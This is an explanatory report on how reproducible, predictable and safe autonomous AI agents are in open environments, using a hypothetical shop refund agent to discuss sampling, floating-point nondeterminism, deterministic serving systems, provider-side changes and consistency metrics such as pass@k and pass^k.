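# Predictable, reproducible and safe behaviour of autonomous agents in open environments

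## What do reproducible, predictable and safe mean for an agent in the open world?

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out without a person directing each step. Examples include a driverless car and a language model that can read a company's records and make payments on its behalf. An agent's behaviour is reproducible if someone can obtain it again under stated conditions, predictable if someone can tell beforehand what it will be, and safe if the harm it causes stays within tolerable limits. These properties are easier to establish in a laboratory than in an open environment, whose states, users and changes the developer does not control and cannot list in advance.

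### An agent that gives refunds

The word "agent" is loosely defined. The international standard on AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989 (published in Britain as BSI's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*, 2023), defines an agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals. This is so broad that it nearly includes a thermostat. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) contrast two company definitions. OpenAI's covers "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's requires the language model to direct its own process and use of tools. Lassiter and Bent argue that this looseness harms reproducibility, because researchers can test quite different systems under the same name.

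For language models, "agent" here means the model together with its tools and its scaffold, the program that gives the model instructions and memory and runs it in a loop. Suppose an online shop puts such an agent in charge of its customer chat, with tools to look up an order, check the courier's tracking page, pay a refund, or hand the conversation to a human. A customer writes that her $40 kettle arrived cracked. The scaffold combines her message with the shop's refund policy and a list of the tools, and sends the text to the model. The model outputs a request to look up the order. The scaffold performs the lookup, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This time the model outputs a message asking the customer for a photograph. After she sends one, it outputs an instruction to refund the $40, and then a closing message.

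A run is one attempt at a task. Its trajectory is the sequence of outputs, actions and observations in it, and a trace is a stored record detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent saw and did. The agent's surroundings include the customer, the order database, the courier, the payment company and the shop's staff, who may edit an order while the agent is working on it. If someone rewrites a paragraph of the refund policy, the agent may behave differently even though the model is the same.

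Before release, the shop's engineers would test this agent on a fixed set of perhaps two hundred written cases, with a script playing the customer. They would restore the database from a copy after each run so that the next run starts from the same state, and an answer key would list which orders deserve a refund. After release, customers improvise, change their story halfway through and send photographs of the wrong item. A refund alters the account, so nobody can run the same case twice except on a copy. Often there is no answer key either. If the courier's record shows a delivery and the customer says nothing came, the shop may never learn who was right.

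Developers can't list everything an open environment holds, but they can state the conditions they intend the agent to work in. Engineers of driverless cars call these conditions the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces the car industry's definition, which is the operating conditions a driving system is specifically designed for, including geography, time of day and kinds of road. ISO's transport vocabulary, in its entry for *operational design domain*, gives the example of a feature that drives only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings. Regulators now rely on the idea. A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems in June 2026, according to UN News's *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft of those rules required manufacturers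 to describe the domain, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed the same approach for AI in general. She argued that nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model across every conceivable use, and that aviation authorities don't attempt anything comparable, but certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements. For the refund agent, the domain might be claims in English about orders from the last ninety days, worth up to $200, with no threat of legal action. The limits of this domain are less clear than those of a car restricted to freeways in dry weather, because the car can sense rain, while the language model has to judge whether a message amounts to a legal threat.

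### Three levels of reproducibility

Reproducibility means that another party, or the same party at another time, can obtain the same behaviour or the same success rate under stated conditions. Consistency is narrower and describes how similar repeated runs of one task are when nothing else changes. Both depend heavily on what counts as "the same", and people with different jobs need different definitions.

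Suppose the agent paid the customer twice for her kettle. The engineer who has to find out why wants the same inputs to produce the same words and tool requests, character for character. Then she can rerun the case on a copy of the database, change one line of the policy, and know that any difference came from her change. If outputs vary between runs, a rerun in which the agent pays only once is little evidence that she fixed the fault, because the agent may have paid once by chance.

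An auditor wants to know whether the agent took the same actions on similar claims, regardless of how it worded its apologies. For example, the auditor would check whether it always asked for a photograph before paying. A weaker test would compare only the results. That might satisfy an accountant, since the right sum reached the right card, but it wouldn't satisfy the auditor, because an agent can refund the correct amount and still break the shop's procedure.

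A customer who opens the chat has some chance of being treated correctly, and the success rate over many runs measures that chance. If the shop's engineers find in March that the agent handles 90% of claims correctly, reproducibility of the success rate means that another team, or the same team in June, finds 90% again within sampling error. With 100 independent claims, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points, so results of 87% and 93% would be compatible. A larger fall might be a sign of drift, a change over time in the agent's behaviour or in the conditions it meets.

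When the customer and the tools give identical replies, an agent that produces identical outputs also takes the same actions and has the same success rate. But the same actions or success rate don't guarantee identical outputs. For example, one agent might get every claim right except those involving gift cards, which are a tenth of the total and which it always gets wrong. Another might have a 10% chance of getting any claim wrong. Although both succeed 90% of the time, two customers with identical claims will always get the same result from the first agent, while with the second there is an 18% chance (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) that only one of them gets the right answer.

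The "stated conditions" also have to include the mix of tasks. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% if a tester picks 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% if the numbers are swapped. Both figures are correct, and with the actual ratio in Germany, roughly three dogs to four cats, accuracy would be 90.7%. Similarly, a shop that receives many gift-card claims every January could see its agent's success rate drop even though the agent has not changed. Wiesbrock proposes attaching probabilities to the operational design domain, so that testers draw each kind of case as often as it occurs in use.

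Robustness is a separate property that describes how well performance holds when the wording, the tools or the surroundings change. ISO/IEC 22989 calls for a constant level of performance "under any circumstances", as quoted in *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page of the responsible standards committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. No agent in an open environment could meet that requirement literally, but it becomes usable once someone has written down the domain in which the agent is meant to operate.

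### Two senses of predictability

The same standard defines predictability as the property of an AI system that enables "reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the output". The committee adapted this definition from a report on privacy, where the assumptions concerned personal data and its processing. The word "output" is inadequate for an agent because stakeholders also need to predict its actions. The shop's manager, for example, cares less about what the agent will write than about what it will pay.

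In the standard's sense, an agent is predictable to the extent that an observer correctly forecasts what it will do, as when the manager reads a claim and says how the refund agent will handle it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) sets out a formal framework for analysing whole "AI ecosystems" of problem instances, systems and users, whose behaviour over time is partly random. A forecast about the refund agent is therefore also a forecast about its customers, and it can be wrong because they changed.

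Feeling able to predict an agent's behaviour is different from predicting it accurately. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) examines that feeling. In its preparatory work, 20 crowdworkers explained what understanding an AI system meant to them, and most mentioned predictability without prompting. The sample is tiny, and it shows what users value rather than how accurate their predictions are. Those predictions may well be poor. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which users' mental models of agents often failed to match the agents' behaviour. Some users hesitated to give an instruction at all because they couldn't tell how far the agent would go with it.

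The other sense of "predictable" concerns the agent's own estimate of whether it will succeed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way. Suppose the refund agent attaches a confidence level to every decision. It is well calibrated if it is right in about 80% of the cases where it states 80% confidence, and likewise at other levels. If the agent is well calibrated, the shop can set a confidence threshold and send claims that fall below it to a human.

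Either kind of predictability can exist without the other. The gift-card agent might state 95% confidence on every claim, including the ones it always gets wrong, and a manager who knows its weakness could still forecast its failures perfectly. She might also be unable to say which of two permitted remedies an agent with excellent calibration will offer. An agent can be predictable in either sense and still fail. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) separates predictability from reliability because failure can be predictable. Predictable failures are often easier to handle, since the manager can route gift-card claims to her staff.

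### Safety as bounded harm

Safety here means that harm stays within bounds even when the agent fails. The standards committee's page defines it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", but doesn't specify whose tolerance counts. A shop may accept a few hundred dollars a week in mistaken refunds, but a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses hasn't agreed to bear the agent's mistakes.

Khlaaf warns against equating safety with a system doing what its makers intended. In her driving example, a system requirement is that the car gets into the correct lane for a turn. The safety requirement limits what the car may do to others on the way. It must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. For the refund agent, "pay customers who are owed money" is a system requirement,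 while "never pay more than $200 in one run" and "never disclose another customer's address" are safety requirements. The agent could break either safety requirement while following its instructions to be helpful.

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it is, so the shop can reduce either. If the payment tool rejects any refund that is above $200 or would take the day's total above $5,000, the shop pays at most $5,000 a day in refunds, even if no one can predict the model's behaviour. This is a simple case of what engineers call runtime assurance. But payment limits don't prevent other kinds of harm, such as the agent telling someone that a scorched kettle is fine to use.

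An agent can be reproducible without being safe, or the reverse. Suppose that when a customer has two cards on file, a refund agent always pays the older one and sends the same message, even when that card belongs to a former spouse. The engineer can reproduce this behaviour and the manager can predict it, but the money goes to the wrong person. Another agent's trajectories might vary without harming anyone. It might check the courier before the order on one run and after it on the next, and word each apology differently, but always pay the right sum to the right card.

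Exact repetition can itself cause damage. *Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2020) describes how a driverless factory vehicle may repeat a path so precisely that it wears down the floor, and suggests randomising the route as one remedy. An agent that gives in to a particular sob story every time has a similar weakness, since the first customer to discover the story can pass it on. But repeatable harm is easier for engineers to find than erratic harm, and they can more easily check whether a fix worked.

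### Where the definitions come from

Much of this vocabulary is older than language models. In 1980 two professional bodies set up a joint committee on the basic terms of fault-tolerant computing, and its work eventually led to *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). The paper calls a system dependable if it can avoid failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". It treats reliability, the "continuity of correct service", and safety, the "absence of catastrophic consequences" for users and the environment, as separate attributes of dependability.

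Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish three stages in how a system goes wrong. A fault is the cause, an error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure is the moment when the service the user receives stops being correct. For the refund agent, the fault could be an ambiguous sentence in the policy. The error would then be a wrong conclusion about eligibility in the agent's working text, and the failure would be the mistaken payment. If a human reviewer catches the wrong conclusion in time, there is an error but no failure. They allow that a system can also fail while obeying its specification, if the specification didn't adequately describe the system's purpose. Reproducibility and predictability aren't on their list of attributes, perhaps because engineers could usually take both for granted in conventional programs.

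Harel and colleagues argue that the classical routine of specifying, building and testing is not enough for autonomous systems. Tests need a specification, which they show is hard to write even for a floor-cleaning robot. It could describe the sweeping, the kinds of dirt or how the floor should look afterwards, and it might also need to cover whether the robot may unplug a cable that is in the way. Goals also conflict. The owner of a chemical plant may want a delivery vehicle on an urgent errand to roll carefully past a stop sign, while the manufacturer, worried about liability, has programmed it to obey signs strictly. Simulation helps, but it always simplifies. Passing a test can also be misleading, because a vehicle that drives correctly between two posts may have misidentified one of them. Engineers also lack an adequate measure of how much of the possible behaviour their tests have covered.

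This argument rests on examples, not measurements, and Harel and colleagues were writing about systems they thought were years away. The refund agent already fits a good part of the description. It has to please customers and protect the shop's money, and it deals with people who haven't been trained to use it. It is simpler than a factory vehicle in one respect, because it has only four tools and the engineers can list every kind of action open to it, though not the messages that will lead to those actions. Gadd's *Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour* traces unwanted behaviour in driverless vehicles to handwritten rules that leave cases out and to learned behaviour that meets conditions unlike its training data. The refund agent has a written policy and a trained model, so it is exposed to both problems.

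Classical testing also assumes that a failed test leads to a repair. In conventional code, an engineer can look for the faulty line and correct it. Wiesbrock points out that a neural network has no such line, only many parameters whose individual meanings nobody knows, and that some errors will always remain. A single test refund, right or wrong, therefore doesn't prove whether the agent is sound or defective. Testers can estimate its error rate if they run enough cases and draw them in the same proportions as the shop's real customers will bring.

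## Why does the same agent act differently on the same task?

If two customers send the refund agent the same message about a cracked kettle, one may get her money at once while the other has to send a photograph. Part of this variation is deliberate, because the software picks a language model's words partly at random. Rounding errors in the computers that run the model cause some of it too. The rest arises because the agent's tools return different information from one day to the next, and because companies alter models and scaffolds without renaming them.

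### Sampling and temperature

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the refund agent has read the complaint and only two tokens are likely to come next. One begins a request for a photograph and has a score of 2, and the other begins an immediate refund and has a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%, so about one customer in four gets a refund without sending a photograph. At a temperature of 0.5, they are 88% and 12%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the higher-scoring token approaches 100%, so the software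 is set to pick the highest-scoring token every time when the temperature is zero.

Providers often discard very unlikely tokens before the draw. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that its Claude models sample only from the most probable tokens, whose probabilities together reach a threshold of typically 0.99 or 0.999. This removes odd tokens, but the refund agent can still choose either of its options.

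The draw uses pseudorandom numbers, which a program computes from a starting value called the seed. With the same seed and the same probabilities, the software should draw the same tokens. In practice, neither fixing the seed nor setting the temperature to zero is enough to make the output repeatable, because the scores change slightly between runs.

### Why temperature zero still gives different text

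Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after every addition, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,230, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,234, rounds this to 1,230, adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, then adds 1,230 to get 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

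Real machines keep more digits, but the same thing happens. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives an extreme case with the numbers 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰. A computer that adds 0.1 and 10²⁰ first gets a total of 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but it gets 0.1 if it adds the two large numbers first. In another test, adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different results, though their true sum is zero.

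This would do no harm if the order never changed. Thinking Machines showed that a popular explanation for why it changes is mostly wrong for language models. According to that explanation, the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish at unpredictable moments and add their results in whatever order they arrive. But multiplying the same two matrices repeatedly on a GPU gives identical bits every time, and the computation that produces a token normally contains no step whose order depends on which core finishes first.

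To use its hardware efficiently, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size rises and falls with the load. The GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide the work differently at different batch sizes. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two processing units and a row of four numbers to add. If only one row arrives, the kernel splits it so that both units have work, and the result is (a + b) + (c + d). If four rows arrive, each unit takes whole rows and adds the numbers in sequence, as ((a + b) + c) + d. The two results may differ in their last digits. The kettle customer's scores therefore depend on how many other people are using the server, even though none of their text enters her computation.

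Thinking Machines measured the effect by asking Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the researchers replaced the kernels with versions that add numbers in a fixed order at any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

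A rounding error changes the text only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. Once one token differs between two runs, the rest of the text soon differs too, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under normal load. In the 80 requests they plotted, the two outputs usually matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and most pairs had almost no matching stretch after it.

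The error that triggers a divergence can be as small as the number format allows. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) traced one divergence to the 280th token, where a score had moved from 24.625 to 24.5 and a competing token overtook it. Those are neighbouring numbers in the 16-bit format that most such models use. This happened with a single request on the server, because one of the standard software components for that GPU gave slightly different results when repeating the same calculation. Batching is the main cause of varying scores, but not the only one.

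### From different words to different actions

Most of these differences affect only wording. *DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature zero under three levels of server load. With the serving software's standard settings, the load had the following effect.

| | Qwen3-30B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems where the text changed | 790 (60%) | 484 (37%) |
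| Problems where the final answer changed | 33 (2.5%) | 16 (1.2%) |
| Lowest and highest accuracy | 93.7%, 94.0% | 94.6%, 94.9% |

The success rate varied by no more than a third of a percentage point, but the text was not reproducible at all. Other tests have shown larger variation in task results. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of hosted models by Atıl and colleagues, in which the gap between the best and worst task results obtainable from repeated runs reached 70%.

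For an agent, the change matters if it alters a tool call. Qi and colleagues took 188 queries from a standard test of how models call external functions and changed only the shape of the batch. The model made a different call on two of them. Two cases are too few for a precise estimate, but agents make many calls in a row. If each of twenty calls independently had the same 1.1% chance of changing, at least one would differ in about 19% of runs. A different call also returns a different reply, which becomes part of the model's input.

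Rounding errors still affect an agent's output when the temperature is raised. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) compared token probabilities across repeated runs of four models on NVIDIA and Huawei processors. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 shifted much less. The formula for temperature partly explains this. At a temperature of 1, a drop of 0.125 in a token's score lowers its probability from 50% to 47% if it was tied with one rival, but only from 99% to 98.9% if it was far ahead. In the tied case, even if a fixed seed gives two runs the same random number, a number between 0.47 and 0.50 would select the original token in one run and its rival in the other. Uncertain decisions are therefore the least reproducible, and a refund agent's difficult claims are likely to involve more of them than its easy ones.

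### What identical output costs

Thinking Machines tested a fix that makes kernels batch-invariant, so that a request gets exactly the same result whatever else is in its batch. To do this, a kernel has to add each request's numbers in the same order at every batch size. For example, when a model reads 1,000 earlier tokens, a standard kernel might split them into as many equal parts as the idle cores can use, such as four parts of 250. A batch-invariant kernel always splits them into three parts of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free. This makes it slower, because no single way of dividing the work suits both a quiet server and a busy one. In Thinking Machines' trial on one GPU, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after some improvement.

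The two most widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, soon added deterministic modes based on this approach. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's mode reduced throughput by 24% to 36% when the server worked through a large backlog. In a smaller test, a server handling 11 ordinary requests generated 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed reproducible output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415 tokens per second.

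Their alternative, LLM-42 (January 2026), lets the fast kernels run and checks the result afterwards. The server generates a few dozen tokens, then recomputes them together in a pass of fixed size, which always adds in the same order. If the tokens agree, the server releases them. If one differs, the server replaces it with the token from the checking pass, discards everything after it and continues from there. Checking many known tokens at once is much faster than generating them one by one, and more than half of the requests never needed a correction. Only requests that ask for reproducibility need this extra work, and in the test with 11 requests the rate was 911 tokens per second.

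CoRun (August 2026) instead keeps the batch size constant. Zhao and colleagues observed that most standard kernels give a request the same result at any position in the batch, as long as the batch size doesn't change. Their system reads each prompt separately, then generates text in batches of exactly 256, filling empty places with dummy entries. On three large models, throughput was 15% to 324% higher than with vLLM's batch-invariant mode. But the padding is wasteful when few people are using the server. With one active request, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode when the batch had more than 64 places. It would suit a shop testing its agent on thousands of stored cases overnight better than one answering a few customers at a time.

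Detent (November 2026) comes closest to normal speed. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant individually, and that batch size affects the result because the serving software uses it to choose among them. Detent analyses the program that makes this choice, finds the smallest set of values to hold constant (six for Llama-3.1-70B and nine for Qwen3-30B), and tunes them to the traffic the operator expects. Each output token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as with the standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. In a direct comparison on live traffic, LLM-42's median response time was 15% to 20% longer than Detent's, even when only 2% of LLM-42's requests were deterministic and all of Detent's were. However, Detent's speed depends on a good forecast of the traffic. One workload of long documents took 4.17 times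 as long with values tuned for short chats as with values tuned for that workload.

These systems ran different models on different hardware, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, in just over a year, the overhead of deterministic serving has fallen from more than 50 per cent to a few per cent in the best cases. Gond and colleagues suggested in January that this overhead might be why companies used deterministic serving mainly for debugging and verification. That explanation is now much weaker for any operator willing to install and tune new software.

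However, a server in "deterministic mode" can still compute different scores for the same prompt. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vosti* that, besides changing the batch size, a server may read a long prompt in pieces, reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same words, or discard those results and compute them again. They tested vLLM's and SGLang's deterministic modes against all of these variations, comparing the scores bit by bit. With Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four configurations passed every comparison. With Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, all four failed some comparisons in every category. For instance, vLLM's mode matched on none of 90 comparisons when the server read the prompt in pieces of different sizes.

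A mismatch in the scores doesn't always change the text, so users would notice differences less often than these results suggest. But the results show that a team has to test its own combination of model and software. Qin and colleagues' engine, Vosti, which they support with machine-checked proofs, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generated text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode.

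### The surroundings change between runs

All of these guarantees apply only to identical input, which an agent in an open environment rarely gets twice. Suppose the shop runs its refund agent on its own machines with perfectly reproducible arithmetic. On Monday the courier's page shows a parcel as in transit, and on Tuesday it shows the parcel as delivered. The agent reads different text and may rightly decide differently. The same is true if an employee corrects the order, the scaffold puts today's date in the instructions, or the agent stores notes about customers and now has one from last week.

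Other users affect the result too. If the payment tool has a limit of $5,000 a day, a refund that succeeds in the morning may fail in the evening because other customers have used up the limit.

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, describe how a small difference can spread through an agent's run. A changed output can lead to a different tool call, which may alter an external resource that later steps rely on. In the studies they review, repeated runs often diverged early but did not necessarily end in different results. A rounding error and an edited web page can therefore have the same effect on a run, and someone who sees only the final result, such as a payment, can't tell which of them caused that effect.

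### Changes behind an unchanged name

Most companies send requests to a provider and specify a model by name, but this doesn't guarantee that the provider will always run the model in the same way. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude on three families of chips, and it reported that three separate bugs degraded Claude's replies in August and early September 2025.

One bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none. A second bug, a configuration error, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third bug was in a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, and could remove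 the most probable token from consideration. It appeared only at certain batch sizes and in certain configurations, and also depended on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools. Anthropic wrote that the same prompt "might work perfectly on one request and fail on the next".

These were faults in serving the model. In 2026 similar complaints had their origin in the scaffold. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces them to three changes that affected its programming agent, Claude Code, and two related products:

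- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to reduce delays. It told users about this in the product, and reversed the change on April 7 after they objected.
- On March 26, it released an update meant to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent kept working without a record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
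- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

Developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's interface saw none of this. The agent's behaviour changed because its scaffold had changed. InfoQ (2026) describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude Code had moved from researching a problem first towards editing first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of her claims, but the symptoms she reported closely match the faults the company admitted.

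Anthropic had tested the word limit for several weeks without seeing a loss. A narrow set of tests can easily miss a drop of that size. If an agent's success rate fell from 90% to 87%, testers would need to run about 900 cases before the change and 900 after it for the difference to reach two standard errors.

Sometimes a provider replaces the whole model. When DeepSeek (2026) launched V4.1-Flash in September, it retired the older V4-Flash but temporarily sent requests made under the old name to the new model. DeepSeek announced this publicly, and it kept customers' software from breaking. But a shop that missed the notice would have had a different model handling its refunds with no change in its own code. DeepSeek also planned to redirect requests for its larger V4-Pro model but dropped that plan before the deadline, according to Yotta Labs (2026), which sells computing services.

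### What a developer can hold fixed

The engineer from the previous section wants to replay the run in which the agent paid twice. If the shop uses an open-weight model, she can keep a copy of the exact weights. If it uses a provider's model, she may be able to request a specific version, but she has to trust the provider not to alter the servers that run it. She can store the scaffold, its instructions and the tool descriptions under a version number, and set the amount of reasoning, the temperature and the seed explicitly so that a new default doesn't change them. The seed works only if the server ties the random numbers to her request, as CoRun does, and not to the request's place in the batch.

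A replay isn't guaranteed to match the original run if the equipment changes. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover changes to the type of hardware, the kernel version, the number format or the number of GPUs that share the model. Detent's outputs likewise match only within one deployment, with one model and one set of fixed values.

Recorded tool replies solve much of the remaining problem. If the scaffold saved what the order database and the courier's page returned, the engineer can feed the same replies back to the agent without paying anyone. This works only while the agent makes the same requests as before. If she corrects the refund policy, the agent might request the customer's earlier claims, which aren't in the recording. She would then need a working copy of the database as it stood on that day. She can copy her own database, but she can't copy the courier's database or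 the customer, who might have answered a differently worded question differently.

Fixing everything also makes the measured success rate misleading. With the probabilities in the example above, a test that always uses one seed might show the agent asking for a photograph every time, although it would skip that step for 27% of real customers. An engineer can fix the seed to find the cause of a fault, but needs many seeds to estimate how often the fault happens.

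Because so much remains outside the developer's control, Mandl and colleagues propose letting the agent's steps vary and checking the result. Before a run, the developer lists the properties that later steps depend on and the conditions those properties must satisfy. Two results count as equivalent if these properties match. For a refund, the properties might be the amount, the card and the presence of a photograph. After the run, a fixed rule or a person accepts or rejects the result. Mandl and colleagues worked through examples from regulated software development on paper, but have not measured how well the method works. A rule that compares the refund amount with the order needs to run before the money is sent, because afterwards it can only report a mistake.

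## How consistent are agents when a task is repeated or slightly changed?

Suppose the shop's engineers run the refund agent once on each of their 200 test cases, and it handles 160 correctly. They don't yet know whether it would handle the same 160 tomorrow, or cope if customers worded their complaints differently. To find out, they would have to run each case several times, then repeat the test with small changes. Several research groups did this with existing agents in 2026. Repeated runs of the same task often ended differently, and in the broadest of these studies, rewording a task hurt performance more than making its tools fail.

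### Two agents that both average 80%

A steady agent and an erratic agent each attempt the same ten tasks repeatedly. The steady agent always solves the same eight and fails the other two. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving any of the ten each time it tries. Both have an average success rate of 80%.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Together they distinguish a steady agent from an erratic one with the same average success rate. A steady agent that solves the same 80% of tasks every time and always fails the rest scores 0.80 on both measures, however large k is. An erratic agent with an independent 80% chance of success on each run of any task has a pass@5 of 1 − 0.2⁵, or 0.9997, and a pass^5 of 0.8⁵, or 0.33.

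The choice between pass@k and pass^k depends on whether someone can check a result before it takes effect. A programmer can have an agent attempt a repair five times, test every version and keep one that works, so she benefits from a high pass@5. The shop can't choose among several attempts once the agent has paid a customer, so it needs a high pass^5, which is the chance that the agent treats all five customers correctly if they send in the same claim.

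Testers don't know an agent's true chance of success on a task, so they estimate these measures from a limited number of runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give the usual estimators. If the agent succeeded on c of m runs of a task, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks. For example, there are 252 ways to pick five runs out of ten. If eight of the ten succeeded, only 56 of those picks contain nothing but successes, so pass^5 is 0.22. Every pick contains at least three successes, so pass@5 is 1. The estimate for a single task is rough, but the errors cancel out on average. Raising each observed success rate to the fifth power would, on average, give too high a figure for pass^5.

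Rabanser and colleagues use another measure, outcome consistency, which doesn't require a choice of k. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², and the overall score is again an average over tasks. The measure equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The steady agent scores 1 and the erratic agent 0.36.

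With few runs per task, chance makes an agent look more consistent than it is. If testers run each task K times, an agent with a true score of S will score S + (1 − S)/K on average. With five runs per task, the erratic agent would average 0.49, and an agent whose every result was a coin toss would average 0.20, although its true score is 0.

### How far a score moves between runs

Most published scores come from a single run of each task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured how much these scores vary between runs for programming agents. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from software projects on GitHub. Automated tests check whether an agent's change to the code works. They combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, producing 60,000 trajectories.

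The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. For instance, Qwen3-32B scored from 21.4% to 26.4% with one scaffold under identical settings. A company that tested its agent once before an update and once after could easily mistake a difference of that size for progress.

The spread depends on how an agent's failures are distributed over the tasks. If the chance of success on task i is pᵢ, the score from one run over N tasks has a standard deviation of

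√(average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / N)

On the shop's 200 cases, an agent like the steady one would score exactly 80% on every run. The erratic agent's score would vary across runs, with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many complete runs of the benchmark a team needs to detect a real improvement with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level. With the median standard deviation they observed (1.5 points), detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs of each version, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Repeating the runs reduces only the noise that comes from the agent. A team still can't tell from them whether the 500 tasks resemble the ones the agent will be given in use.

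Lowering the temperature from the model's recommended value to zero did not reduce the standard deviation of the scores for any of the six pairings of model and scaffold. For Qwen3-32B with the simpler scaffold, it rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Rounding and batch sizes can alter a model's output even at temperature zero, as the previous section explained.

The runs diverged early. With DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for programming, two runs first differed at a median of the fifth token at the recommended temperature and the 56th at temperature zero. In both cases, the agent still had about 99% of its work ahead. Such differences can affect the result. For example, Qwen3-32B had to change a component of the web framework Django, and two runs at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. In one run, the agent then planned to search for the component by name,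 guessed which file it was in, and looked only there. It guessed the right file but inserted its new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the other, it planned to look through Django's source code, searched a whole directory, and found the right place for the change.

The following results for two of the combinations show how much success depended on such accidents.

| Model and scaffold | pass^5 | Average success rate | pass@5 |
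|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

Both agents fall between the steady and the erratic type. If DeepSWE-preview had been perfectly steady, all three of its figures would have been 34.4%, whereas with a 34.4% chance of solving each task, its pass^5 would have been 0.5% and its pass@5 88%. It therefore solved some tasks nearly always and others almost never, but its results varied on many tasks.

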